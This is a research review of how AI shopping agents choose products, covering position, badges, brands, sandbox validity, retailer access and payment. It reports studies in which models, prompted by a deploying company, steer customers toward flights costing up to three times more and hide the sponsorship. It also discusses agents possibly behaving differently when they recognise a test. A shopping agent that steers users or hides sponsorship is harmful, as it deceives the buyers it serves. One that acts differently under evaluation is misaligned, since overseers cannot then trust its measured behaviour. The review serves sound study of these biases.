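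Position can have opposite effects at the two stages. If an agent opens a product near the top of the list 60% of the time and buys it on 15% of those visits, the chance of a sale is 9%. If it opens the same product further down only 40% of the time but buys it on 25% of those visits, the chance is 10%. This could happen if the agent works down the list and favours the page it read last, as some models may have done in ABxLab. A sandbox that tested only the choice stage would show a clear preference for lower positions, although sales hardly differ.

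When an agent opens every product in a short list, leaving out the inspection stage does little harm. For longer lists, a one-page sandbox seems more likely to understate the position effect for an agent that reasons little and accepts the first suitable product. Wadi and Ma's results imply that using the decline in clicks from the Expedia data to correct for this would usually overcorrect. For agents that search widely and reason at length, even the direction of the error is uncertain.

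Searching may also change how much badges matter compared with position. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge had an effect similar in size to the top row for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In the smaller shop that Li and colleagues built, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning bought the best product every time when the shop promoted nothing. That rate fell by 3.3 pp when the shop added only badges and more prominent reviews, by 1.7 pp when it added only scarcity and popularity notices, and by 25 pp when it changed only the ranking. The ranking determined what the agent saw first, while a badge could only make a visible product look better. But the requests may account for some of the difference, since a badge can do little to sway an agent that knows exactly which features the user wants.

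## How real products and specific requests change what agents choose

The model behind a shopping agent has usually learned something about the brands on sale from its training data, and the agent's user may want a particular kind of product. A sandbox that changes the brands or the user's request may also change what the agent buys.

### Three kinds of test product

Researchers can stock a mock shop with real listings, real listings with altered prices or ratings, or products from invented brands.

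Unaltered listings match what the model learned about the products in training, as listings in a live shop usually do. But well-known brands also tend to have more reviews, so the agent's choices don't show whether it responded to the brand or to the reviews.

Altering the listings separates the two, but the page may then contradict the model's memory. Suppose a model remembers that a stapler costs $15 and sees it in ACES for $20. It may respond to the price itself or to the difference from the remembered price. The logit model that Allouah and colleagues used cannot tell these apart, because

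$$\beta \ln\frac{\text{price}}{\text{remembered price}} = \beta \ln(\text{price}) - \beta \ln(\text{remembered price})$$

The last term is the same in every trial, so it becomes part of θ, the constant for a product's general appeal. The estimated price coefficient would still be right for this stapler, but it might not apply to a brand whose price is new to the model.

An agent can't use this knowledge when the brands are invented, so it has to rely on the page alone. Most of the catalogues that ShopGym generates use invented brands. They suit a study of page layout, but the unfamiliar names may themselves make the model more cautious.

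### How a familiar name affects the choice

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

In a further test, a small advantage in rating or price was enough to overcome this preference. Agents chose the invented brand about 4% to 6% of the time on equal terms, but 64% to 80% of the time when it had the smallest advantage that Chu and Hou tried. They estimate that agents would choose it half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Claude Sonnet stayed with the real brand most often. With the smallest rating advantage, it chose the invented brand 22% of the time, compared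 with 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A brand name therefore worked much like the nudges in ABxLab, which had the most influence when ratings and prices were equal.

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, rank five real product pages from the Italian market for each of 24 requests. On one of the five pages, the researchers replaced the brand, the product name and other names that could identify the maker. That page's average rank worsened from 3.21 with its own names to 3.65 with invented ones.

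Inventing only the product name on a page lowered its rank by 0.14 places. Whether the brand was real mattered more than how popular it was. With the same invented product name, a little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand, but a famous brand did not rank clearly higher than a little-known one.

Some versions of the page contradicted the model's memory by describing one company's product under another company's name. This mismatch lowered the ranking by about 0.08 places, too little to distinguish from zero. That is mildly reassuring about altered listings, though Monaco and colleagues did not alter prices or ratings. Replacing all the names on a page also did not fully hide the real brand from the models, which guessed it correctly 38% of the time when asked.

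*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found a similar loss for a single brand in a simulation of online shoppers. The product received 468 likes under the name Neutrogena and 332 under the invented name "Neutrovia", with nothing else changed.

Chu and Hou's first test probably overstates the brand effect in live shops, which would rarely show one famous brand beside nine unknown ones with identical ratings. A sandbox with only invented brands may understate it. Without a familiar name to break ties, agents might rely more on position and badges than they would among brands they know.

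Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by having another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although three quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote their pages, the gain was only about 0.02 places. Their rewrites had to keep every fact and roughly the same length, whereas the model in Allouah and colleagues' study saw the competing listings and their market shares and had more freedom over what to mention.

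### Which products and brands the models favour

In another ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled only the positions of the listings. They used how often each model chose a product to estimate the product's market share if agents did all the buying. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. An even split would give each of the eight products 12.5%. The models never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

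These shares come from a choice among eight products, whereas a retailer may sell hundreds of fitness watches, including other Fitbits. The brand, the price and the reviews could each explain why one model chose the Inspire so often.

Monaco and colleagues studied how far recommendations concentrate on certain brands. They put 80 Italian questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people searched for its name on Google. When the models could search the web, they named or cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

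Web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. This part of the study could not rule out that some popular brands are better.

How often agents mention a brand is a poor predictor of how often they buy it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) lists 26 categories in which the brand that models most often name differs from the one they most often pick. For coffee, they name Starbucks but pick Stumptown. Across these categories, the brands they named were market leaders, while the ones they picked were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following.

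### Repeating a request on consumer interfaces

Chatbots also change their recommendations from one answer to the next. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested this with 117 product queries that real users had typed, with a median length of eight words. In September 2026 they sent each query three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to their APIs (interfaces for developers), and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. They collected 1,536 responses.

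The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the total number of different products across the two. Two lists of five products with two in common, for example, would have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. When they repeated the same query, the average overlap was 0.178 on the ChatGPT website, 0.287 on the Gemini website and 0.421 for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the method counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

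The audit did not measure brand concentration. Recommendations could be concentrated in one brand even if the lists vary, since a chatbot could recommend a different Samsung phone each time. But because of this variation, one answer is weak evidence of a model's preferences, and estimates of market shares need many repetitions.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that most earlier research on product recommendations used APIs. When they sent the same query to a website and its API almost simultaneously, the source domains overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The website and the API may have run different models or settings, which could explain part of the gap. The gap is still a reason to check API results on the interface that consumers use.

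### When the user states a preference

The audit excluded highly specific queries, so its results describe how chatbots respond to broad ones. ACES uses an even broader, generic prompt, so its results show the model's default preferences.

Cherep and colleagues tested whether information about the user changes such defaults. They gave six of their models short profiles, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." Other profiles described how much the user trusted experts.

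One stated preference was enough to dominate the agents' choice. When the user distrusted expert recommendations, the nudge effect almost disappeared and occasionally reversed. When the user valued them highly, the agents followed the nudge nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. User profiles that stated preferences about price or ratings had similar effects. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches because the agents did not weigh them against the product's other features.

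These profiles mentioned the feature the researchers were testing. Most requests do not, since someone who wants a quiet hairdryer rarely has a view on badges. Such a request can still weaken a bias by making the products less alike to the agent. If only one hairdryer is quiet, its position should hardly matter. In the ACES tests where only one product met the stated budget, colour or brand, the three main models made almost no mistakes.

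If several products fit the request, the bias can still affect the choice among them. Suppose a user asks for a black stapler and two identical ones fit, one in the top row of the ACES grid and the other directly below it. With the 2025 coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4, the odds would be 3.4 to 1 in favour of the upper one (a 77% chance of selection), the same as under a generic prompt. On a large marketplace, hundreds of staplers may be black, so position and badges can still have plenty of influence even when a request sounds specific.

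Describing the buyer had a weaker effect in the study by Monaco and colleagues. Before each question, they added three sentences about the buyer's life stage, experience with the product type and attitude to price. When the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, the link between a brand's popularity and how often the models mentioned it weakened by about 18%. Only 12 of the 36 comparisons for individual models and sectors were statistically significant, but the link was weaker in 11 of those 12. The descriptions did not include whether the buyer cared about well-known brands, which may be why most of the bias remained.

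### A commercial test of four agents

*Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) presents a test of shopping agents by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. The test's results deserve less weight than those of the academic studies because both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Justine Moore is an investing partner at Andreessen Horowitz and co-wrote its thesis on an AI-powered commerce revolution, according to Fortune's *The great AI commerce startup opportunity according to Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). The Prompting Company sells help with getting products into chatbots' answers, according to TechCrunch's *The Prompting Company snags $6.5M to help products get mentioned in ChatGPT*.

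*Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a test of four agents that covered 1,270 prompts and 11,307 completed runs. When one agent chose a product, at least one of the other three also chose it 73% of the time. Each choice had three chances of a match, so this figure can reflect much weaker agreement between any two agents. If each of the other agents independently agreed 35% of the time, at least one would match in about 73% of cases. All four agents had the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases.

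More specific requests changed which product won:

| Request | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|
| Shark or Dyson hairdryer, no particular need | Shark, 91% |
| Hairdryer for fine or colour-treated hair | Dyson, 51% |
| Hairdryer for daily use | Dyson, 88% |
| General graphic design software | Canva, 78% |
| Design software for professional output | Adobe, 100% |

The agents never chose Adobe under the general request, so a sandbox with only a generic prompt would have given it a market share of zero. Yet they all chose it every time for professional work, which shows that specific needs did not necessarily make the agents disagree more.

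The test also suggests that a lower price does not always help a seller. EconoTimes reports that agents choosing between a cheap seller and a more trusted one avoided the cheap seller once its discount exceeded 50%. In the ACES formula, a lower price always makes a product more attractive, but the random changes in ACES seldom halved a price. The sellers in this test also differed in trustworthiness, so price may not have been the only reason agents avoided the cheap one.

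### When the agent has to discover what the user wants

Users may not put all their specific needs in a request. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) has 662 tasks built around a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products with 21.4 million reviews. Each task has ten requirements on average. About 60% are in the user's request, 20% are in a profile the agent has to open, and 20% come up only if the agent asks the right question.

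In one task, the user wants a phone charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which the agent must recognise as micro-USB. According to the profile, the charger should also be black. If the agent asks about ratings, the user replies that the charger needs at least 3.5 stars.

The agent works with structured product data and can make up to 100 tool calls to find one product. A task counts as solved if the agent recommends the intended product or another that meets every requirement. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the share of requirements met from each source.

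| Model | Tasks solved | From the request | From the profile | From questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

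Indirect wording made the tasks much harder. Average accuracy fell from 51.8% when the request expressed at most one requirement indirectly to 27.2% when it expressed three or more indirectly. Almost every model opened the profile, so the agents often had the information but failed to use it.

Du and colleagues did not randomise positions or badges, so their scores are not evidence of bias. But the scores give some reason to doubt that specific requests protect users from it. An agent that overlooks a third of the user's requirements is acting on a vaguer request, so more products will seem to fit. Its default preferences could then determine which one it buys.

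The benchmark has some artificial features. Most products are related to electronics, and the user is a script that recognises questions by keywords. In a check, it failed to recognise 3.7% of 651 well-aimed questions. Some requirements also repeat catalogue errors that no customer would ask for, such as a charger with an operating system called "2-COIN".

### Baskets, budgets and coupons

In ACES and EComAgentBench, the agent chooses a single product. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 291 tasks in a simulated marketplace that each require several products, such as the parts of a computer or a meal for a group. Of these, 151 involve ordinary goods, 90 involve takeaway food or rapid delivery, and 50 involve both. Each task has a budget and five or six coupons, some of which the agent can't combine.

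To make sure that every task had a solution, the researchers first had an agent assemble a workable basket, then created the coupons, budget and user's request to fit it. The agents under test could choose a different basket, and passed if the products suited the request, the coupons were the best available, the total was within budget, and the final answer was clear and gave the correct amounts.

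Li, Mao and colleagues tested 11 models with and without reasoning. The table shows results for four of them. The result before each slash is with reasoning, and the result after it is without.

| Model | Suitable products | Best coupons | Within budget | All requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% / 64.9% | 94.2% / 39.2% | 86.3% / 61.9% | 61.2% / 14.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% / 64.3% | 91.8% / 68.4% | 83.5% / 78.4% | 52.9% / 30.2% |
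| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.8% / 60.1% | 93.8% / 79.4% | 87.3% / 82.8% | 50.2% / 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% / 76.6% | 93.1% / 91.8% | 80.4% / 82.5% | 49.8% / 11.3% |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the best overall score. The last column partly measures presentation, which matters little for a study of choices. Claude Opus 4.6 chose products and coupons about as well without reasoning as with it, but its answers met the presentation criteria only 19.6% of the time without reasoning, compared with 92.1% with it.

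Coupons can also make it cheaper overall to choose a more expensive product. Suppose a basket costs 95 yuan, including a cable for 10 yuan, and a coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 100 yuan. If the agent replaces the cable with one that costs 16 yuan, the basket comes to 101 yuan and the user pays 81. An agent minimizing the total should therefore choose the more expensive cable, but a price coefficient estimated in a single-product sandbox would predict that it chooses the cheaper one.

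## What differs when deployed agents buy from real retailers

In most of the experiments described so far, a trial ends when the model names a product or puts it in a cart. A deployed agent still has to complete the purchase. The company running the agent gives it instructions and tools, the retailer may block it, the user may have to approve the purchase, and the payment has to go through. Each of these can change what the user receives, even if the model has the same biases as in a sandbox.

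### From a choice to an order

The chance that a session ends with an order for product *j* is

$$P(\text{order}_j) = P(\text{choose}_j) \times P(\text{approve}_j \mid \text{choose}_j) \times P(\text{complete}_j \mid \text{approve}_j)$$

A sandbox such as ACES estimates the first factor. The company's instructions and the retailer's access rules can change that factor, because they affect what the agent looks for and which products it sees. The other two factors come from the user's approval and the payment.

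Suppose an agent picks the upper of two kettles 60% of the time and the lower one 40% of the time. The upper kettle costs more, so the user approves it 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the lower one. If every payment succeeds, 30% of sessions end with an order for the upper kettle and 36% with an order for the lower one. The retailer's sales would suggest a slight preference for the lower kettle, although the agent clearly prefers the upper one. If the user approved both equally often, sales would split 60/40, matching the agent's picks.

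Steps after the choice can also go wrong. In *Agentic Commerce World*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where software checks each decision by an agent before it can affect orders, stock or payments. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full marks on 63 of 200 tasks, some as a buyer and some as a seller. It lost the most marks on the evidence behind its decision in 28 of the 63, on carrying out the transaction in 18, on the choice itself in 8 and on authorisation in 6, with ties in the other three. These results suggest that the choice is seldom the weakest step, but they don't measure biases between equally suitable products, because the tasks have answers that software can check.

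### Instructions from the company that runs the agent

The company that runs a shopping agent usually gives the model a system prompt, which contains instructions the user doesn't see. The company also decides whether the agent reads web pages, search results or a product feed, which may be one reason the ChatGPT and Gemini websites cited largely different sources from their APIs. In ACES, the researchers wrote the instructions and had nothing to gain from any product, whereas a company may earn more from some products than from others.

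*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton and University of Washington study that Shopifreaks described, examined this conflict of interest using sponsored flights. In each trial, the model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website for a customer who wanted to fly to Mumbai that day. The two flights on offer left from New York on similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500, about 1.7 to 3 times as much. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random in every trial so that the models' biases for or against particular airlines would cancel out.

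Wu and colleagues tested three versions of a system prompt that named the sponsoring airlines. In one they asked the model to "prioritize displaying" those airlines' flights, in another they asked it to "try to guide customers" towards buying them, and in the third they told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The prompt in the main experiment did not mention any commission. They meant all three versions as suggestions that left the model free to recommend the cheaper flight, and found no significant difference between them.

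| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3-Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Shopifreaks had reported 15. The prompt also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to more privileged customers 64% of the time and to less privileged ones 49%. Only eight models recommended it to less privileged customers more than half the time.

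In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models that the company would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. The models responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the customer's finances. Many of them may therefore have been following the company's request without calculating how much the company would earn.

### Why this need not contradict ACES

In ACES, agents shopped for the user and tended to avoid products with a "Sponsored" badge, which was only a label on the page. In the flight study, the sponsorship appears in the instructions from the company deploying the model. A model that avoids sponsored products in the first setting might still promote them in the second.

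In another of Wu and colleagues' flight experiments, the customer had already asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that avoided the badge, still brought up the sponsored alternative in 94% to 100% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting.

The ACES estimate may therefore hold for an agent that works for the user and visits a shop with sponsored listings, but have the wrong sign for an agent that a retailer instructs to promote its sponsors. The flight study is also a simulation. It describes two flights in text and involves no booking, so it can't show how often real companies give such instructions.

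A company could also remove a bias through its instructions, for instance by telling the agent to sort products by total price before choosing. Telling a model whose interests to serve is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90% of trials.

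Users may be able to counteract the company's instructions themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that average fell to 1.0%, and the average for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero.

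Maier and colleagues also show that grading failures can distort such figures. In their first attempt, the model that graded the answers had too little room to finish its reasoning and marked every trial as unclear. This produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%.

### Which retailers let agents in

Retailers had no common policy on outside agents in late 2026. The table gives four examples from October, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

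| Retailer | Policy on outside shopping agents |
|---|---|
| QVC | Agents can complete purchases |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout |
| Walmart | A shopper can pick a product in Gemini, then Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while building its own |

ACES took its listings from Amazon, so its pages most resemble those of a live shop that tries to keep outside agents away. At Walmart, Google's agent can start choosing a product and Walmart's agent can continue, and each company can give its own agent different instructions.

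PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of the most recent purchases made with some help from AI ended on Amazon's own website. Since Amazon blocks outside agents, shoppers probably finished most of these themselves or with Amazon's own tools. Anyone who did so saw Amazon's ranking and badges directly, whatever a chatbot had recommended.

Blocking agents does not always work, because an agent can visit a site without identifying itself. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent operating inside its users' accounts. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, the dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself.

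### A benchmark that varies the merchant

*Get In, Decide, Prove*, an October 2026 benchmark by staff at the company Evolutionairy AI, measures access more systematically. It varies the merchant while keeping the buyer's instruction and the method of visiting fixed, whereas most benchmarks test different agents on the same shops. It checks whether an agent can reach the offer, whether the published terms are enough to determine if the offer meets the buyer's conditions, and what evidence of those terms would remain after a purchase.

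The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of visitor: a simple program that identifies itself as a bot, an automated browser that also identifies itself, and an ordinary browser where an AI assistant works while the user is present and approves each step. The first two record any barrier they meet and never try to get around it.

The researchers tried the home pages of 555 sites belonging to merchants that two payment processors name as clients. Neither self-identifying visitor could read the home pages of 105 sites (19%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The merchants are not a random sample of online shops, and a readable home page doesn't guarantee a usable checkout. Three of the four large merchants assessed in full refused these visitors at their offer pages.

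An agent that can access a retailer's site may still lack the information it needs. At one resort, the researchers wanted three nights within a fixed budget. The page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether the stay fit the budget. None of the four large merchants published enough information to confirm that an offer met all of the buyer's conditions. In a wider assessment of 330 merchants with online stores, the full price was clear at only 18.

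Each product in ACES has a single price, so the agent never has to guess the total. When a page leaves out tax or delivery, the displayed price is a less reliable guide to what the user will pay, so an agent might give more weight to badges or ratings, or reject the offer.

### How a blocked shop changes the choice set

An agent that can't access a shop can't respond to its layout, badges or promotions. But losing access to one shop can make the agent more sensitive to these cues in other shops, because the remaining products may be more evenly matched.

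In a conditional logit model of a choice among three kettles, the best kettle might have a weight of 6 and the other two a weight of 1 each. Only a shop that blocks the agent sells the best one. If another shop puts a badge on one of the ordinary kettles, and the badge adds one point of utility, that kettle's weight is multiplied by about 2.72.

| | Without the badge | With the badge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
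| Agent can enter every shop | 12.5% | 28.0% | 15.5 pp |
| Best kettle's shop blocks the agent | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 pp |

The badge has the same coefficient in both rows, but blocking one shop makes its effect in percentage points 1.5 times as large. Cherep and colleagues' results from matched pairs suggest that the coefficient may also change. If the blocked shop sold one of the ordinary kettles instead, the best kettle would still be available and a badge would have a smaller effect than in the second row.

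A seller therefore needs to know which competitors the agent can reach. An estimate from a mock shop with all three kettles would be too low for an agent that can't reach the best one, even if the mock shop copied every page perfectly.

### What the user sees before approving

Some agents need the user's consent before they buy. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), people played the buyer and decided whether an agent should buy a product automatically, ask first or not buy it. They saw the buyer's relevant history and current instruction, along with details such as the price, availability and return policy. The situations were invented, so people might be more or less cautious with their own money.

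User approval can correct a bias when the user notices that the product is too expensive or lacks a feature, but it is less likely to correct a position effect. If the agent presents one suitable stapler and asks for a yes or no, the user cannot tell that an equally good one was passed over because it was in the bottom row. Asking for several options would help only if the agent had considered them fairly.

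The agent can also describe the product in ways that make approval more likely. When the models in the flight study suggested a sponsored flight the customer hadn't asked for, they concealed the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, but the price in only 21%. A customer asked to approve such a booking would usually see the price but not learn why the assistant suggested it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people used either a search engine or a conversational agent to choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and didn't tell the participants. Persuasion by the agent nearly tripled the selection of sponsored books. Participants always made the final decision themselves, so a person's approval alone is a weak safeguard against a bias that the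 company deliberately adds.

### Visa's test of 22 models

In November 2026, Visa released the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, one of the largest commercial tests of shopping agents. Visa (2026) reports that 22 models from 12 developers each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, or 990 runs in total. The tasks involved products such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances.

Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, a Fortune article, that the customer was another AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. In one task, the customer mentioned a television brand that a relative had recommended, and the model had to ask questions to find out the budget, the video formats and the need to play games.

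To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. A model that guessed the right television without asking about games would fail. The models passed 57.2% of runs.

About 54% of the failed runs, or 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer, because a run also failed if the model hadn't uncovered every requirement. The failure rate is therefore higher than the rate of unsuitable purchases.

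The two best models, a Gemini model and a Meta model, each passed 82% of their runs, followed by a Claude model with 76%. Each model had 45 runs, so the gap between 82% and 76% is about three runs. An OpenAI model came sixth with 64%, and the weakest model passed 29%.

The results also varied between attempts. Models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. If every run had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, they would be expected to do so 18.7% of the time (0.572³). Some combinations of model and task were therefore reliably easier than others, but a model that passed once could easily fail the next time.

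Visa has a commercial interest in this market because it sells services for purchases by agents, which it presents as an answer to consumers' low trust in AI payments. In 2025 it introduced a protocol to help retailers tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, as Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025) reported. A test result showing that agents are promising but unreliable supports Visa's case for these services, although the scoring rule is public and Visa lets people try the tasks themselves.

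The test offers little evidence on whether findings from simulated marketplaces hold when agents buy from real retailers. Its runs did not end in real orders, though Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. The test measured how well models discovered a customer's needs, and did not vary product position or badges to see whether these affected the choice.

### Payment and completed purchases

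Payment systems can also limit which products an agent can buy. If an agent can pay at only one of two shops, it may choose that shop's product even when the other offers a better one. The sales record would then show an apparent preference that was caused by the payment system and would disappear once the second shop accepted the agent's payments.

Payment systems can also record what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses cryptographically signed records of the user's instruction and the cart. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that such records do not prove the cart matched the request. If an agent chose a stapler because of its position, the payment could still be valid and would not reveal the bias.

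Consumers were slower to use AI for buying products than for choosing them. One large assistant scaled back its own checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchants' sites. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people had adopted AI for shopping but not yet for payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). A Visa survey that month found that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

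Visa has worked with more than 30 European card issuers on live purchases by agents, at merchants including lastminute.com and Frasers. These purchases show that an agent can complete a paid order. To learn whether a product's position or badge influenced the order, researchers would also need to know what else the agent saw and what it would have bought if the page had been different.

### Recognising a mock shop and spending real money

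None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether agents choose differently when they recognise a mock shop or when the money is real, so any answer for now rests on indirect evidence.

Mock shops often contain clues that they aren't real. They may stock brands that don't exist, leave out product pages or put an "Overall Pick" badge on a poorly rated product. In the simple ACES tests, some models dismissed a difference between products as a display error. This shows that they can draw conclusions from an odd page, but not that they suspected an experiment.

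If a model infers that it is probably being tested, the effect on its measured bias is hard to predict. It might compare prices and ratings more carefully and appear less biased than it would be at a real retailer, or it might treat the most prominent cue as the intended answer and appear more biased. If recognizing a test does change a model's behavior, more realistic sandboxes should reduce the problem, though a model could still detect that a familiar shop has the wrong name.

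Real money affects a model less directly than it affects a person, because the model doesn't lose anything if it overpays. It responds to the text, images and tools it receives. If these were identical in a mock shop and a live one, the model's chance of choosing each product would be the same, whether or not somebody's card was charged afterwards.

A deployed agent would seldom receive the same inputs as an agent in a simulation. An agent with access to a real payment card might have a spending limit, a tool that asks for confirmation and a system prompt that warns against mistakes. Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a purchase it shouldn't have, which gives companies a reason to write cautious instructions. Such instructions could make an agent check more products before buying, or prefer well-known brands and retailers because they seem safer.

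## How to test whether a sandbox result holds on a live shop

None of the studies described so far measured the same agent's bias in both a sandbox and a live shop. ShopGym came closest with its twins, but it compared whether agents completed tasks, not which products they preferred.

Comparing a sandbox result from one study with a live-site result from another can mislead, because the studies may differ in more than the setting. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer users into something they did not intend. On websites the researchers generated, false signs of popularity worked on an agent running GPT-5 in 88.6% of attempts. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added false signs of popularity to live websites, where they worked on an agent running GPT-5 only 6.7% of the time. This gap may not come from the setting,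 because the studies also used different tasks, offers and agent software. In one SusBench example, the false claim advertised a free trial that the agent could decline.

### One agent in two shops

A better test would give the same agent the same request in a sandbox and in a live shop, and make the same random change to the page in both. To measure the effect of a badge on a stapler, for example, researchers could proceed as follows:

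1. They fix the model version, the system prompt and the request.
2. They open the live results page and save a working copy, which serves as the sandbox.
3. For each session, they decide at random whether the agent visits the live page or the copy, and whether the stapler carries the badge.
4. The agent shops in a fresh browser with no history.
5. Software records which stapler the agent tries to buy.

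This produces four groups of sessions. The badge's effect in each shop is the stapler's chance of selection with the badge minus its chance without it. The sandbox's error is the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{error} = (P_{\text{sandbox, badge}} - P_{\text{sandbox, no badge}}) - (P_{\text{live, badge}} - P_{\text{live, no badge}})$$

If a badge raises a stapler's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% in the sandbox but from 10% to 15% in the live shop, the sandbox overstates the badge's effect by 9 percentage points.

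A plainer sandbox, such as the grid that Allouah and colleagues built for ACES, could show the same staplers to another set of agents. The results would then bear on all three positions in the dispute. If biases generally carry over, results from both the grid and the copy should match those from the live shop. If biases carry over only from realistic sandboxes, the copy's results should match and the grid's should not. If neither set matches, the sceptics are right, at least about that shop, model and badge.

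*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), which studies choice experiments on people, focuses on whether an experimental effect matches the real-world one even for the same individuals, treatments and outcomes. Testing the same shopper in a sandbox and a live shop is easier with agents than with people, because a person may remember products from the sandbox when they see them in the shop. An agent without stored memory starts every session afresh, so researchers can send it to both places thousands of times.

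### Scoring direction, ordering and size

Two effects agree in direction if both are clearly above zero or both are clearly below it. A live estimate of +1 percentage point with a margin of error of 4 points would not settle whether the effects agree, even if the sandbox estimate were also positive.

The ordering of models is easy to overinterpret. Cuvin and colleagues ran their six agents on generated sites and on saved copies of real web pages. The GPT-5 agent was the fourth most susceptible on the generated sites and the second most on the real pages. But five of the six agents were within 5 pp of each other on the real pages, and each figure had a standard error of about 3 pp, so the change in rank may be chance. Matching ranks can also be chance, especially in an experiment with only three models, where two unrelated rankings match one time in six.

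To test whether the size of a sandbox result holds on the live shop, researchers should state in advance how large an error they would accept, such as 3 percentage points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the error lies between −3 and +3 points. Finding no significant difference between the sandbox and the live shop isn't enough, because a small experiment would rarely detect one. Researchers should also compare coefficients as well as percentage points.

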